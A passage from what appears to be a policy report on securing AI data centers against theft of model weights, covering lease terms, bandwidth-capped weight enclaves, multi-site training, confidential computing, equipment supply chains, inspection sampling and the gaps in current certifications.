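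Commercial tenants usually want as many connections as possible. Under the CoreWeave lease, the landlord must make several independent fiber companies available on request. Their cables meet the tenant's in "meet-me rooms", and the tenant orders the connections through the landlord. An SL5 tenant would keep its enclave's cables out of these rooms. The wider SL5 network may link sites, but only through two encryption devices in a row from different manufacturers. The lab should keep these devices inside its own Red Zone, where the landlord's staff can't reach them.

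The device that enforces the speed limit also has to be in space the lab controls, and every cable out of the enclave must connect through it. The management network's cables are the easiest to overlook. Cloud companies use this network to restart servers and update their firmware remotely. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) warns that an attack on it can spread across a whole cluster. If the management network bypasses the limit, an attacker can use it to take the weights out at full speed.

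The draft lets the lab set the limit. It assumes that the model is much larger than the output anyone needs from it, and requires other controls where that isn't true. A lab can make a low limit more workable by removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or by summarizing results before they leave the enclave. The model in the enclave could also send out only a plan for an experiment, for a less capable model outside to carry out.

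*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) takes this idea further, proposing a possible design for the most capable models. A weaker model outside the enclave would write the full response and send questions to the stronger model inside, whose replies would be only a few bits long. This would suit difficult questions with short answers better than long pieces of original work.

A site that serves the public can't set such a low limit on outgoing data. An attacker who controls its servers could hide pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking whether the model could have produced the answers the site sends out. This is meant to make a hidden theft take days or years instead of minutes or hours, as a step from SL3 to SL4. The lab should run the checking machines itself, because if a cloud company's servers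 are compromised, their checks on their own answers can't be trusted.

It is not settled whether an enclave can share a building with other tenants. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether it needs its own rack, room or building. The Foundation for American Innovation restricts its analysis to training sites with a single owner and a single tenant, and warns that other arrangements make the problem much more complicated. Until there is better guidance, a lab that wants SL5 should occupy the whole building.

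### Training across several sites

Training normally requires constant traffic between accelerators. Each group of accelerators works on part of the data, calculates how the weights should change, and combines its result with the others' before taking the next step. If a step takes ten seconds, the groups combine results 8,640 times a day.

Two Weight Enclaves can't train a model together this way. An update contains one number for every weight, so each update to the 2-terabyte model in the earlier example is also about 2 terabytes. Sending one over a 1-megabit-per-second line would take 185 days.

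A car is much faster. Suppose the sites are 300 miles apart, the car averages 50 miles per hour, and the drives read and write a gigabyte per second:

- Copying the update to drives: 2,000 ÷ 1 = 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes.
- Driving: 300 ÷ 50 = 6 hours.
- Loading it at the other site: another 33 minutes.

The trip takes about seven hours plus security checks, so the sites could exchange updates once a day, which is thousands of times less often than in normal training.

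Some training methods need far less communication between sites. In one called DiLoCo, each site takes many training steps alone before combining its results with the others'. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) calculates that a network of small groups of chips could use it for a training run of more than 10²⁵ operations, with each group needing less than 40 megabits per second of bandwidth. But researchers have mostly tested gaps of tens or hundreds of steps, not the thousands that a daily exchange would require. During a long gap, the sites' copies of the model drift apart, which can make the combined model worse.

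Running such a method over a slow network link to avoid the couriers would still expose the model to theft. A 40-megabit-per-second line could carry the entire 2-terabyte model in less than five days. An uncompressed update is as big as the model, so any line that can deliver one update a day can also deliver the whole model to a thief in a day.

Compressing the updates helps, but probably not enough. If software shrinks each update to 1% of its size, or 20 gigabytes, a daily exchange needs about 1.9 megabits per second. With the sixteenfold compression that Brown and colleagues estimated, the stolen model would be 125 gigabytes, and a thief using the whole line could take it in just over six days. Training would stall meanwhile, which staff should notice. If the thief used only a tenth of the line, the theft would take about two months and might look like normal variation.

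Thiergart and colleagues ask for ideas on how to train across sites under these rules. Their one example, which they call speculative, is reinforcement learning with a daily exchange on physical media. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the graded results. Much of the computing goes into these attempts, which each site can run without contacting the others. Two sites could run separately during the day and exchange updates by car at night.

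Shipping drives of model updates between two sites, one in each direction every day, would mean 730 shipments a year, each needing vetted couriers. An update is less useful to a thief than the full weights, because the thief also needs the model it changes. Even so, the lab should encrypt the drives and send the keys separately.

Most labs would find it simpler to give each site a different job. One campus could train the model and others could run the finished version, so the lab would have to move new weights only when it released a new model. Sites without an enclave could handle experiments with less capable models. A region with several medium-sized data centers could still be useful to a lab at SL5, but probably not for one large training run.

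### How confidential computing limits trust in the landlord

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that keep data encrypted or isolated from the machine's operator while the machine processes it. It lets a lab run a model on somebody else's server without giving that company's administrators the weights. The process works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, which gives the chip an identity that others can't easily forge.
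2. When the chip starts, it accepts only built-in software signed by the manufacturer and records what it has loaded.
3. The chip signs this record and sends it to the lab. This step is called attestation.
4. The lab checks that the chip is genuine and is running the approved software. Only then does it send the key that unlocks the weights.
5. The weights arrive encrypted, and the machine decrypts them inside protected memory that its ordinary operating system can't read.
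6. The chips encrypt what they send each other, and the machine encrypts the results before they leave the protected area.

If everything works, a cloud administrator with full control of the operating system sees only encrypted data, and a technician who takes a drive gets only an encrypted file. The lab can also refuse to send the key to a machine that someone has moved or altered, if the record shows the change.

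Commercial products don't yet do all of this as well as SL5 requires. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area in the server's main processor, according to Thiergart and colleagues. The lab therefore has to trust the processor's manufacturer as well as Nvidia, and a flaw in either product can expose the weights. The draft calls for the accelerator to control its own isolation. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, does this by leaving the main processor out of the trusted part of the system.

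An attacker can also misuse approved software. Attestation doesn't prevent this, because it shows only which program is running, not whether the program is safe. Each operation may be harmless alone, but a compromised server might run several in an order that leaks data. Ascend-CC checks the order of tasks to prevent this. A lab could instead combine operations into larger blocks and verify that the blocks don't leak data, alone or in combination. This requires no help from the chip manufacturer, but it makes the lab's software harder to write.

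The most serious limitation for a rented building is that manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their threat models, and a landlord's technicians may be able to open the server. In October 2025, the academic paper TEE.fail showed that a person with physical access could extract secret keys from recent Intel and AMD server processors using equipment that cost less than $1,000. These included keys that prove a machine is genuine, so the attack also undermined Nvidia's protection, which relies on those processors.

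Nvidia announced its Vera Rubin platform in January 2026 and says it extends confidential computing across a whole rack, including the main processors, the accelerators and the links between them. This is useful for frontier models, which are too large for one chip. But the system may still not withstand someone who opens it. A buyer should ask Nvidia which physical attacks the platform is designed to resist, and whether the accelerators can now protect their memory without help from the main processor.

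A July 2026 NIST workshop included a talk on attestation involving several parties, which could suit cases where the lab, the cloud company and the hardware owner all need to check a machine (NIST, 2026). ETSI, a European standards body, has published security requirements for AI computing platforms, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*.

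For now, confidential computing protects well against a host's remote administrators and is useful against a technician with a few unsupervised minutes, but it protects poorly against an intelligence service that can work on a server undisturbed. It also doesn't stop a landlord from cutting the power. A lab should use it wherever it rents servers, but still needs locked doors and two-person integrity for its most valuable models.

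### Lease terms that help

Exclusive control of the hall is the most valuable lease term. The lab's own guards, locks and cameras should protect the entrance, and the landlord's staff should enter only with an escort, except in emergencies. Scheduled work is easier to supervise than emergency work. Under the CoreWeave lease, a tenant that gives 30 days' notice and pays the extra cost can ask the landlord to change planned maintenance.

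The lab also needs the right to inspect. CoreWeave's landlord must obtain certain security certifications within six months after the first hall opens, so a lab that brings in weights on the first day should send its own inspectors before then. The lab should also be able to test the guards without warning and see the door records and camera footage for the areas around its hall.

A veto over staff and vendors lets the lab keep out people who haven't passed its vetting. The lease should base the veto on the vetting standard, because a veto based on nationality could break employment law. Morgan Lewis also recommends that tenants negotiate a right to replace the company that operates the building if problems arise. Replacing the operator is more practical than objecting to one technician after another.

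A change of owner can undo all of this, so the lab should have advance notice of any sale and the right to object. The CoreWeave lease generally restricts sales to buyers who aren't competing with CoreWeave, fighting it in court or under sanctions, and who have enough money and experience to run the building. These conditions are useful, but they mostly protect CoreWeave. A buyer that worried the lab, such as a fund with links to a foreign government, could meet them. One provision allows the tenant to be told who the buyer is before the sale closes, but this is "not required".

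Financing can also change a building's ownership and contracts. Leases normally let a lender take over the property if the landlord stops paying its debts. Applied Digital later reported new lease, guaranty and assignment agreements connected with refinancing for buildings on the same campus. A lab's security terms should therefore also bind lenders and later owners.

When a lab rents capacity from a cloud company that is itself a tenant, the lab should try to get a separate contract with the landlord. Google's agreements with Fluidstack's landlords are a good model. Google isn't the tenant, but the landlord has to tell it about a default and let it fix the problem. A lab could ask for the same rights over security, requiring the landlord to report a break-in directly to the lab and let the lab's staff secure the hall.

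The lab should also plan how it will leave. Ninety days may be enough to move a model's files, but the lab also has to find other capacity and account for every drive. Under the CoreWeave lease, the landlord may dispose of anything left in the space that the tenant doesn't collect within 30 days of a written notice. A lab should never let a landlord dispose of its storage devices. If a fire makes the building unusable, the lab needs access to the wreckage before anyone clears it.

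### What a lease can't do

Damages under a lease can't fully compensate a tenant for the loss of a model. CoreWeave's lease caps the landlord's total liability, and neither side owes the other for indirect losses such as lost profits. If a guard let a thief in, the landlord might have to pay for the stolen hardware but not for the tenant's lost lead over competitors. A tenant normally couldn't claim for harm to national security either. Higher penalties would make the landlord more careful, but no landlord could pay the full value of a frontier model.

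A tenant's threat to leave is often unconvincing. CoreWeave can end its lease early for any reason, but only by paying all the rent due for the rest of the term. It can also leave if the landlord breaks the lease, but it must first give notice and allow time to fix the problem. A landlord can fix a broken lock in that time but can't reverse the theft of weights. A lease for a site that holds frontier weights should let the tenant suspend work immediately, stop paying rent and leave without a penalty after a serious security breach.

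The usual incentives also favor speed. If CoreWeave's landlord delivers a hall late, it owes CoreWeave a rent credit for each day of delay beyond a grace period. A tenant that wants secure construction should include passing the security tests in the definition of a finished hall, so that the landlord can't meet its deadline by skipping them.

Labs have the most influence before they sign a lease. The Kentucky lease averages about $950 million a year, and a landlord would accept many inconvenient rules for that much rent. But the building may be hard to change by the time a tenant appears. Under an agreement with Middlesex Township (2026) in Pennsylvania, a developer might not have to name the tenant for one phase until after the township has approved the final development plan. A lab that joins a project that late can still negotiate over guards, cameras and visitors, but it may have to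 accept the building's structure and its neighbors.

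## Equipment and its suppliers

Guards and walls can't protect weights from a server that someone altered before delivery. A large AI data center buys equipment from many companies, which buy parts from many more. A buyer can't vet them all equally, so it needs to know what an attacker could gain from each kind of equipment.

### What a site buys

The table lists the main purchases in the rough order they arrive.

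| Equipment | What it does | What tampering could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers and switchgear | Lower the grid's voltage, route power and isolate faults | Stop the site |
| Generators and batteries | Supply power when the grid fails | Stop the site |
| Chillers and pumps | Remove heat | Stop the site or damage machines by overheating them |
| Building controls | Run power, cooling, fire protection and doors | Stop the site, or help a thief reach the weights |
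| Racks, pipes and power cables | Hold, cool and feed the machines | Usually neither, unless they conceal a device |
| Data cables | Carry data between machines | Expose unencrypted data |
| Switches and optical transceivers | Direct data and convert it to light for fiber cables | Expose unencrypted data or stop the site |
| Servers and storage | Hold the weights and feed them to the accelerators | Expose weights and keys |
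| Accelerators | Run and train the model | Expose weights or corrupt training |

Servers, the equipment that poses the greatest security risk, arrive last. A developer may order electrical transformers before it has a tenant, but by the time anyone orders servers, a lab has usually signed on and can insist on its own suppliers.

Because outgoing data is capped, an altered server inside a Weight Enclave would need months to send out the weights, but it could send an encryption key instantly. The few devices that store keys or enforce the cap therefore deserve more scrutiny than any other equipment.

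### Keeping power and cooling away from the weights

IAPS lists tampering with hardware before installation among the attacks that defenders neglect, and its examples include cables, cooling and power systems. A developer could reply that most of this equipment has nothing to do with weights. Transformers, generators and chillers need no network path to protected information, so the SL5 draft standard allows them in a Black Zone or outdoors. An attacker who hid a device in one of them could cut the power but couldn't read any files.

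The reply is correct for most heavy equipment. A developer can buy a transformer from a supplier it doesn't fully trust without endangering the weights, provided it has planned for an outage. Other power and cooling purchases need more care.

Building controls, which engineers call operational technology, run a building's power, cooling, fire protection and doors. Putting them all on one network is convenient because a single screen can then show the whole building, but an attacker who got in through a pump controller might also be able to unlock a door or silence an alarm for an accomplice. Doors, alarms and cameras should therefore have their own network. Manufacturers of cooling and backup power equipment may also want a remote connection to diagnose faults. A one-way link, which lets readings out but physically can't carry commands in, gives them most of what they need.

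Equipment inside the data hall is harder to separate from the servers than equipment outside it. In liquid-cooled racks, the pumps and power units may be connected to the same management network that operators use to restart the servers, so someone who tampers with a pump could use it to reach machines that hold weights. A designer can put this equipment on a separate network and use a simple on-off signal to shut the servers down when the cooling fails.

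An attacker could also use an altered power unit in a rack, inside the room's shielding, to infer secrets from a chip's power draw. IAPS counts such side-channel attacks among the neglected threats and judges that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against them. Rack power units should therefore go through the same checks as servers, even if the transformers outside don't.

### How long the equipment takes to arrive

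Published waiting times for transformers range from under a year to five years, mainly because they cover different sizes.

- Giga Energy, which sells electrical equipment, gives more than 40 weeks for the ground-level transformers that data center projects typically need.
- Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* gives more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 for the largest.
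- Analysts at PwC, whom pv magazine (2026) cites, give up to four years for high-capacity units.
- The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* gives three to five years for the biggest.

Many articles quote an average of 128 weeks. The law firm Foley & Lardner traces that number to a survey from the second quarter of 2025, so it is well over a year old.

Other equipment is also scarce. According to The Next Web, some suppliers have sold nearly all their switchgear through 2028, and GE Vernova's backlog of gas turbines reached 100 gigawatts in early 2026. The research firm Wood Mackenzie expects data centers to take up to 40% of the US electrical equipment market by 2030, up from less than 2% in 2020. Energy Central's *US data center electrical equipment market surges to $65B* reports the firm's forecast that the largest cloud companies' sites will need nearly 9,400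 ground-level transformers in 2030, up from about 1,500 in 2025. The shortage may ease, since Rystad expects factories to add nearly 200 gigavolt-amperes (roughly 200 gigawatts) of transformer capacity in 2026, with the US adding the most.

The Standard's *US AI expansion hit by power shortages* puts the usual build time for an AI data center at under 18 months, or about 78 weeks. If a transformer takes 128 weeks to arrive, the developer has to order it almost a year before construction starts. Many developers evidently don't order that early. Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* cites a Bloomberg report's forecast that close to half of the US projects planned for 2026 would be delayed or canceled, partly because of shortages of transformers, switchgear and batteries.

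These waits make sabotage more attractive. An attacker who destroys a large transformer could put part of a site out of service for years if the owner has no replacement. Techstrong.it, a technology news site, puts transformers, switchgear and batteries at less than 10% of a data center's cost, so an owner worried about sabotage could guard against a long outage by keeping a spare transformer in a secure yard, at little cost relative to the whole site.

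### How much comes from China

US imports of high-power transformers from China rose from fewer than 1,500 units in 2022 to more than 8,000 by October 2025, according to Techstrong.it. The US also depends heavily on China for optical transceivers, the small modules that connect switches and servers to fiber cables. *FCC proposes import ban on Chinese optical transceivers* (Martindale, 2026) puts China's share of the world market at 56%. *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts Chinese firms' share of supply at two-thirds.

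US server imports have shifted away from China. The Coalition for a Prosperous America, an advocacy group, calculates in *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot* that China supplied 51% of US imports of computing equipment by value in 2020 and only 4% in 2025. Mexico (36%), Taiwan (34%) and Vietnam (14%) supplied most of the rest in 2025. But a server assembled in Mexico can still contain circuit boards, power units and small controller chips from China.

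Country of origin is only a rough guide to risk. IAPS considers Chinese components especially risky but warns that products made elsewhere may be vulnerable too. A foreign intelligence service can recruit a worker in a Mexican factory or intercept a shipment from Taiwan. Avoiding Chinese components mainly removes the easiest method, in which the Chinese government orders a company to cooperate.

### What hurried buyers accept

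A developer that orders equipment too late has few good options. It can buy from a supplier it has never used, refurbish an old unit, or take over another project's order. Giga Energy says late buyers look for orders that others have canceled.

Equipment is harder to check when it comes from a new supplier, a previous owner, or a canceled order. A new supplier has no record of good deliveries. Used equipment may still contain a previous owner's software, and nobody may know who has repaired it. A unit from a canceled order was built to another buyer's specification, and the new owner had no chance to inspect it during manufacture. For a plain transformer, this mostly raises the risk of a breakdown, but a used network switch or door controller is a serious security problem, and a site that holds frontier weights shouldn't buy either secondhand.

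Late substitution is harder to notice. A contractor who finds two weeks before the opening that the approved door controller is out of stock may install a similar one to meet the deadline, leaving drawings that still show the approved model. Contracts should let builders substitute pipes and power cables freely but require the security team's written approval for anything that contains a processor or a network port. Keeping a few dozen approved controllers in a storeroom costs little and removes most of the temptation to substitute.

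### US restrictions on foreign equipment

Most electronic devices need approval from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) before anyone can import or sell them in the US. The FCC keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk, and it refuses to approve new models of anything on the list. The list has named five Chinese equipment makers since 2021, including Huawei and ZTE. Two others, Hikvision and Dahua, make security cameras, and their entries mention surveillance of critical infrastructure. Since late 2025 the restrictions have expanded from named companies to whole categories of foreign equipment.

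| Date | New models the FCC stopped approving | Relevance to an AI data center |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Devices with radio modules from listed companies | Small, since Red Zones ban wireless devices |
| December 2025 | Foreign-made drones and their critical parts | Drones for patrols and surveys |
| March 2026 | Foreign-made consumer routers | Very small |
| July 2026 | Devices with logic-bearing parts, such as processors, from listed companies | Possibly cameras, controllers and network equipment |
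| July 2026 | Foreign-made power inverters and mobile robots | Battery backup, and robots for patrols or repairs |

The inverter rule affects data centers most directly. An inverter converts a battery's direct current into the alternating current that most equipment uses. The FCC's notice (2026) quotes the agencies' warning that foreign firms could switch inverters off remotely or use them to collect data. In *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices*, the law firm Wiley expects the rule to cover battery backup systems in data centers. The rule applies even to inverters that American companies make abroad, unless the Department of War or the Department of Homeland Security exempts them.

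A site can still buy older foreign inverters, because the FCC lets companies keep importing and selling models it has already approved. Transformers, switchgear and chillers aren't on the FCC's list.

US restrictions on Chinese data center hardware, the most important measure for AI sites, are still unsettled. In February 2026, the Trump administration shelved such restrictions ahead of a summit with Xi Jinping, according to Semafor's *Trump administration holds off on China tech curbs* (2026). By August, the FCC was drafting a ban on new Chinese optical transceivers, according to a Reuters report in Gulf Times, *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026). Officials hoped to publish the ban by the end of the year, but Reuters' sources warned that the FCC might still change or drop it. In mid-September, *China optical transceivers avoid US FCC curbs*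 (Lee and Cheng, 2026) reported that the FCC's updated rules on components did not cover Chinese transceivers.

A ban on Chinese transceivers would help, but perhaps less than its supporters expect. Its stated aim is to prevent theft, malware and disruption. A compromised transceiver can read only the data that passes through it, so encrypting traffic between machines removes most of the theft risk, whoever made the part, but it doesn't stop a transceiver from failing on command. A ban would also remove more than half of the world's supply while builders are on tight schedules, and they might turn to unfamiliar brands with Chinese parts inside. *Trump’s China crackdown could target AI data center gear* (Hendel and Desrochers, 2026) reports that industry officials are anxious about how broad the ban would be.

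IAPS recommends mapping the Chinese components in AI data centers before moving their supply chains to more trusted places. It suggests that the Commerce Department map the components in US data centers and use its powers over foreign technology to discourage companies from buying them. For sites abroad, the department could attach conditions to export licenses for chips. The mapping seems the more urgent step, since regulators can't judge what a ban would cost without knowing which parts have no substitute.

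### The supply rules in the SL5 draft standard

A law that applies to every buyer can't be strict enough for a site that expects top state attackers. Thiergart and colleagues set out a series of additional rules:

1. The buyer keeps an inventory of its suppliers, recording what each one provides and how critical it is.
2. For critical parts, it uses lists of approved bidders and manufacturers, and where possible more than one supplier.
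3. Contracts pass the same security duties on to subcontractors, and the buyer also investigates its suppliers' suppliers and the companies that supply those.
4. Inspectors check critical hardware for counterfeits and tampering before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests.
5. The buyer tests a sample of accelerators to confirm that their security features work.

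An inventory of equipment and its suppliers costs little, and is probably most needed at sites where several companies own the equipment. The landlord may buy the door controllers, the cloud company the switches, and a leasing firm the accelerators. If each keeps a separate list, nobody can find every unit from a supplier that turns out to be compromised. The lease should require all of them to contribute to one inventory.

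Lists of approved suppliers are common in government purchasing. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, recommends requiring a higher level of trust in suppliers of more critical products. Shortages make such lists difficult to follow. If the only two approved manufacturers have three-year queues, managers will press for exceptions, so the security team should approve several suppliers for each critical item before anyone needs them.

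The rule that passes duties down the supply chain is the least certain of these. A small factory that makes connectors for hundreds of customers has little reason to let one data center inspect it. Large cloud companies can insist on an inspection, but a regional developer usually can't. The draft also leaves much of the detail to NIST's general supply chain guidance, which was not written for AI hardware.

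Buyers can't add tamper protection and isolated memory to accelerators later, so contracts have to specify them before the manufacturer finalizes the chip design, which can be years before delivery. Only the largest customers have enough influence to get these terms, so most sites will depend on what those customers negotiate.

### Hardware a lab can fully trust

For SL5, RAND calls for hardware that is either internally developed or extremely reliable. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is less strict, calling for custom development only of critical components whose supply chain risk is unacceptable. It says the developer should then keep the source code and tests so that it can maintain the component itself.

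A strict reading of RAND's version would rule out most commercial servers. No lab makes everything itself, and even companies that design their own accelerators generally pay another firm to manufacture them. *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* (Lee, Ashok et al., 2025) surveys research on hardware trojans, which are hidden changes that an attacker inserts while a chip is being designed or made. According to the SL5 draft, a backdoor added during manufacturing can bypass every other protection. The US government has a Trusted Foundry program for making sensitive chips, but private companies can use it only when they work on government contracts.

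A workable compromise is to apply RAND's rule to a few simple devices. A lab could commission its own hardware for limiting outgoing data, storing keys and controlling the enclave's doors. Each device does one job, so a small team could understand the whole design and have two separate firms examine it. For accelerators, the lab has to rely on the manufacturer and on the limits around the enclave.

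Better tests for chips would reduce that reliance. IAPS proposes that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, hire two program managers, one for AI hardware security and one for physical supply chains. That would be a small expense for the government.

IAPS also wants companies and governments to share reports of breaches and near misses. Most AI companies don't have to report incidents, and OpenAI chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker had no link to a foreign government. Sharing matters even more for hardware, because a planted device found in one site's shipment may also be in other sites' shipments from the same factory.

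### Whether inspectors can keep up with construction

The earlier example site has 100,000 accelerators. At eight to a server and nine servers to a rack, that makes 12,500 servers in about 1,400 racks. Inspecting every server would take 100,000 person-hours if two people needed four hours to open each one, compare it with photographs of a known good server, X-ray its main boards and check the software stored in its components.

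Inspecting a random sample of servers takes much less work than inspecting all of them. If an attacker has altered 1% of the servers, each randomly chosen server has a 99% chance of being unaltered. The chance that all 300 servers in a sample are unaltered is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered server. The required sample grows quickly as the share of altered servers falls.

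| Altered servers out of 12,500 | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding at least one | Time for 100 inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | About 300 | 3 working days |
| 10 | About 3,200 | 6 to 7 weeks |
| 1 | About 11,900 | 24 weeks |

Inspecting a sample of machines works well against widespread tampering, such as a batch of counterfeit parts or an attempt to sabotage a whole cluster, but badly against a thief, who may need only one altered machine in the right place. A sample of 300 has a 2.4% chance of including that machine.

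The table also assumes that inspectors recognize every altered server they open. If they recognize only half, the chance of success in the first row falls from 95% to about 78%, and they would miss a single altered server half the time even if they inspected every server in the building. Detecting changes inside a chip may require laboratory analysis, which usually destroys the chip.

The draft doesn't say how many accelerators to sample. The sample tests check whether security features work as designed, and a few dozen units may be enough to find a design flaw that affects every unit. Finding one altered unit is much harder. The draft separately calls for inspecting critical hardware before first use but doesn't say whether that means every accelerator.

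If the servers arrive over six months, about 96 inspectors working 40 hours a week could inspect every one as it arrives. At $100 an hour, the work would cost $10 million, a tiny fraction of the price of the servers. If the servers arrived over two months, to match the pace of Meta's tents, the site would need nearly 290 inspectors, and few regions could supply that many trained people. Each inspector would also have a chance to alter a server, so they would all need vetting and would have to work in pairs.

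Most sites would do better to inspect some kinds of equipment more thoroughly than others. Inspectors can examine every device that stores keys, limits outgoing data or connects an enclave to anything else, because there may be only a few dozen. They can also check every storage server that will hold complete weights, and a random sample of the remaining servers in each shipment. The lab should choose the sample after delivery, so that nobody at the factory or on the truck can predict which machines the inspectors will open. It should also assign servers to racks at random, which makes it difficult for an attacker to get an altered machine to a particular place.

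## Checking whether a site meets a level

Data center landlords often answer security questions from prospective AI lab tenants with certificates. These save an assessor some work, but the common ones don't show whether a building can keep weights from a foreign intelligence service. A clean record is also poor evidence of security. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there were no confirmed, publicly documented thefts of model weights as of December 2025, so even badly guarded sites have a clean public record.

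### What certificates show about a building

| Certificate | Who grants it | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | An accounting firm | A company's controls fit general criteria and its own description; a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over several months | Any particular attacker; often, work that other companies do |
| ISO 27001 | A certification body | A company manages its security risks systematically | How strong the walls, doors and guards are |
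| FedRAMP High | The US government, after an outside assessment | A cloud service is fit for the government's most sensitive unclassified data | Anything outside the approved service; most spying on stray signals |
| ICD 705 accreditation | A US government official | A room is fit for the most sensitive intelligence | The suppliers and software of the servers inside |

In a SOC 2 audit, the company describes its own service and chooses its own controls. It may exclude work done by other companies, which can leave gaps on a leased campus. The landlord's report may exclude the guard company, the cloud company's may exclude the landlord, and the lab's may exclude both. All three reports can be clean even if no auditor has tested the guards. An assessor should ask for the complete reports, which list the exclusions, the failed tests and the tasks left to customers.

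ISO 27001 certifies a company's system for managing security. Only 14 of the 93 controls in its annex are physical, and a company may omit any control if it can justify doing so. The certificate applies only to a stated scope, which may include a headquarters but not the data center.

FedRAMP High has firmer requirements, drawn from the same NIST catalog of security controls that Thiergart and colleagues use for their draft SL5 standard. But mantraps, clearance rules for unescorted entry, two-person approval of critical commands and emissions protection are optional extras in that catalog, and none of them are on NIST's high-impact list, which FedRAMP High builds on.

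ICD 705 accreditation comes closest to SL5's requirements for a building. Most commercial sites can't get it, because the government accredits a room only when an agency needs it for classified intelligence. A landlord who advertises a hall as "built to ICD 705" may mean only that the drawings follow it. An accredited meeting room elsewhere on the campus doesn't show that the halls meet it either.

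A recent, clean SOC 2 report that covers the right building is reasonable evidence that a site meets the physical requirements of SL2. SOC 2, ISO 27001 and FedRAMP High all fall short of SL3, because none of them requires guards from the lab or a high-end security firm, or machines that no other organization uses.

### Why ordinary standards fit AI sites badly

In February 2026, the Foundation for American Innovation published a gap analysis that compares widely used standards, including SOC 2, ISO 27001 and several from NIST, with the needs of a site that trains frontier models. Its main finding is that none of these standards were designed for AI training, though it describes many of their controls as essential for any data center.

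According to the analysis, one gap in existing standards is that they don't adequately cover who may read or change checkpoints, which are copies of the model. The analysis recommends treating systems that store checkpoints as highly privileged.

Another gap is monitoring. Operators of ordinary data centers inspect traffic as it enters and leaves. In a training cluster, most traffic moves between machines inside the cluster and may move too fast to inspect. Cluster operators may also hesitate to isolate a suspicious machine because stopping a training run wastes expensive computing time.

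According to the analysis, current data center standards rarely recommend enough protection against stray signals at unclassified sites. Labs and operators therefore have to treat an AI site like any other data center or improvise rules that outsiders can't easily compare. The proposed remedy is to start with NIST's high-impact controls and add requirements for AI.

The analysis compares documents and doesn't test buildings, so it shows that a site could pass an ordinary audit with these gaps, but not how many certified sites have them. It also covers only training sites with one owner and one tenant, so a leased campus probably has further gaps.

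### Official standards so far

IAPS found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centers and proposed developing one in phases, starting with current best practices. The US government began this work with SP 800-239, a draft NIST published in July 2026 that analyzes threats to the computing environment and suggests basic protections. The draft leaves the site perimeter, building, power and cooling controls, supply chain and personnel to a "correlative initiative", so it omits most of what someone needs to know to assess a building.

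NIST took comments on the draft until September 25. Companies don't have to follow it, but the law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), says a final version may end up in government contracts, as earlier NIST publications have. Wiley also notes that the draft treats security as a responsibility shared by operators, tenants and model owners but focuses more on operators. A lease should still specify who is responsible for each security measure.

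The missing topics did come up at a NIST workshop a few days before the draft appeared. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026) lists construction, operational technology, and physical and personnel security among the topics. According to the NIST agenda, speakers presented three projects that could fill the gap:

- A standard framework for AI data center security, from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
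- An SL3 standard from RAND.
- "AI705", the SL5 Task Force's adaptation of ICD 705 to AI data centers.

As of early December, none of the three seems to be public, and neither does anything labeled the "correlative initiative", though drafts may be circulating privately. RAND published a report in August, but it proposes a design for secure inference sites, not a standard for judging other buildings.

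Even finished standards will lag behind the technology. Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026) reports that a NIST official said the agency's standards can't keep pace with AI. The Telecommunications Industry Association's guide, *Securing AI Data Centers with Integrated Standards*, notes that no single standard covers every scenario. For now, an assessor can use RAND's 2024 lists for SL3 and SL4 and the task force's draft for SL5. The assessor should name the version in the findings so that a later assessor can tell whether the site or the standard has changed.

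### Assessing a site step by step

To define the protected area, the assessor first asks which attackers the site should stop and whether it should prevent sabotage as well as theft. The assessor should base the boundary on the network diagram, because the SL5 draft requires any system with network access to protected information to be inside a Red Zone. A control room in another building may therefore belong inside the boundary even if it stores no weights. The assessor then walks the whole boundary with the drawings and records who controls each door, duct, pipe and cable that crosses it.

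The assessor traces every copy of the weights from training to retirement, asking where each checkpoint, backup and test copy went. The site should also count its storage devices, because paper records aren't enough. The number it has received should equal the total number installed, in storage, returned and destroyed. Any difference means devices are missing or the records are wrong.

Software may eventually do some of this tracing. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a system from the company OPAQUE that ties weights to approved machines. The system's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips, so the system isn't yet a substitute for counting drives.

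Testers should try every door on the boundary, including those that unlock for a fire alarm. They should run alarm drills by day, at night, during shift changes and in bad weather. They should measure response time from when the alarm sounds to when a guard reaches the right door, not to when someone answers the radio.

To check staff vetting, it is better to pick names from the door records than from the vetting files, and then ask for each person's file. This exposes people who got in without vetting, who would not appear in a sample taken from the vetting files. The same method works for equipment. The assessor picks devices from the racks and asks for records of who supplied, inspected and installed them.

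Before the site opens, the assessor should take particular care to check who has remote access to the controls for the building's pumps and doors. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers and operators, relays warnings from US agencies that state-sponsored attackers are gaining access to critical infrastructure networks ahead of future attacks.

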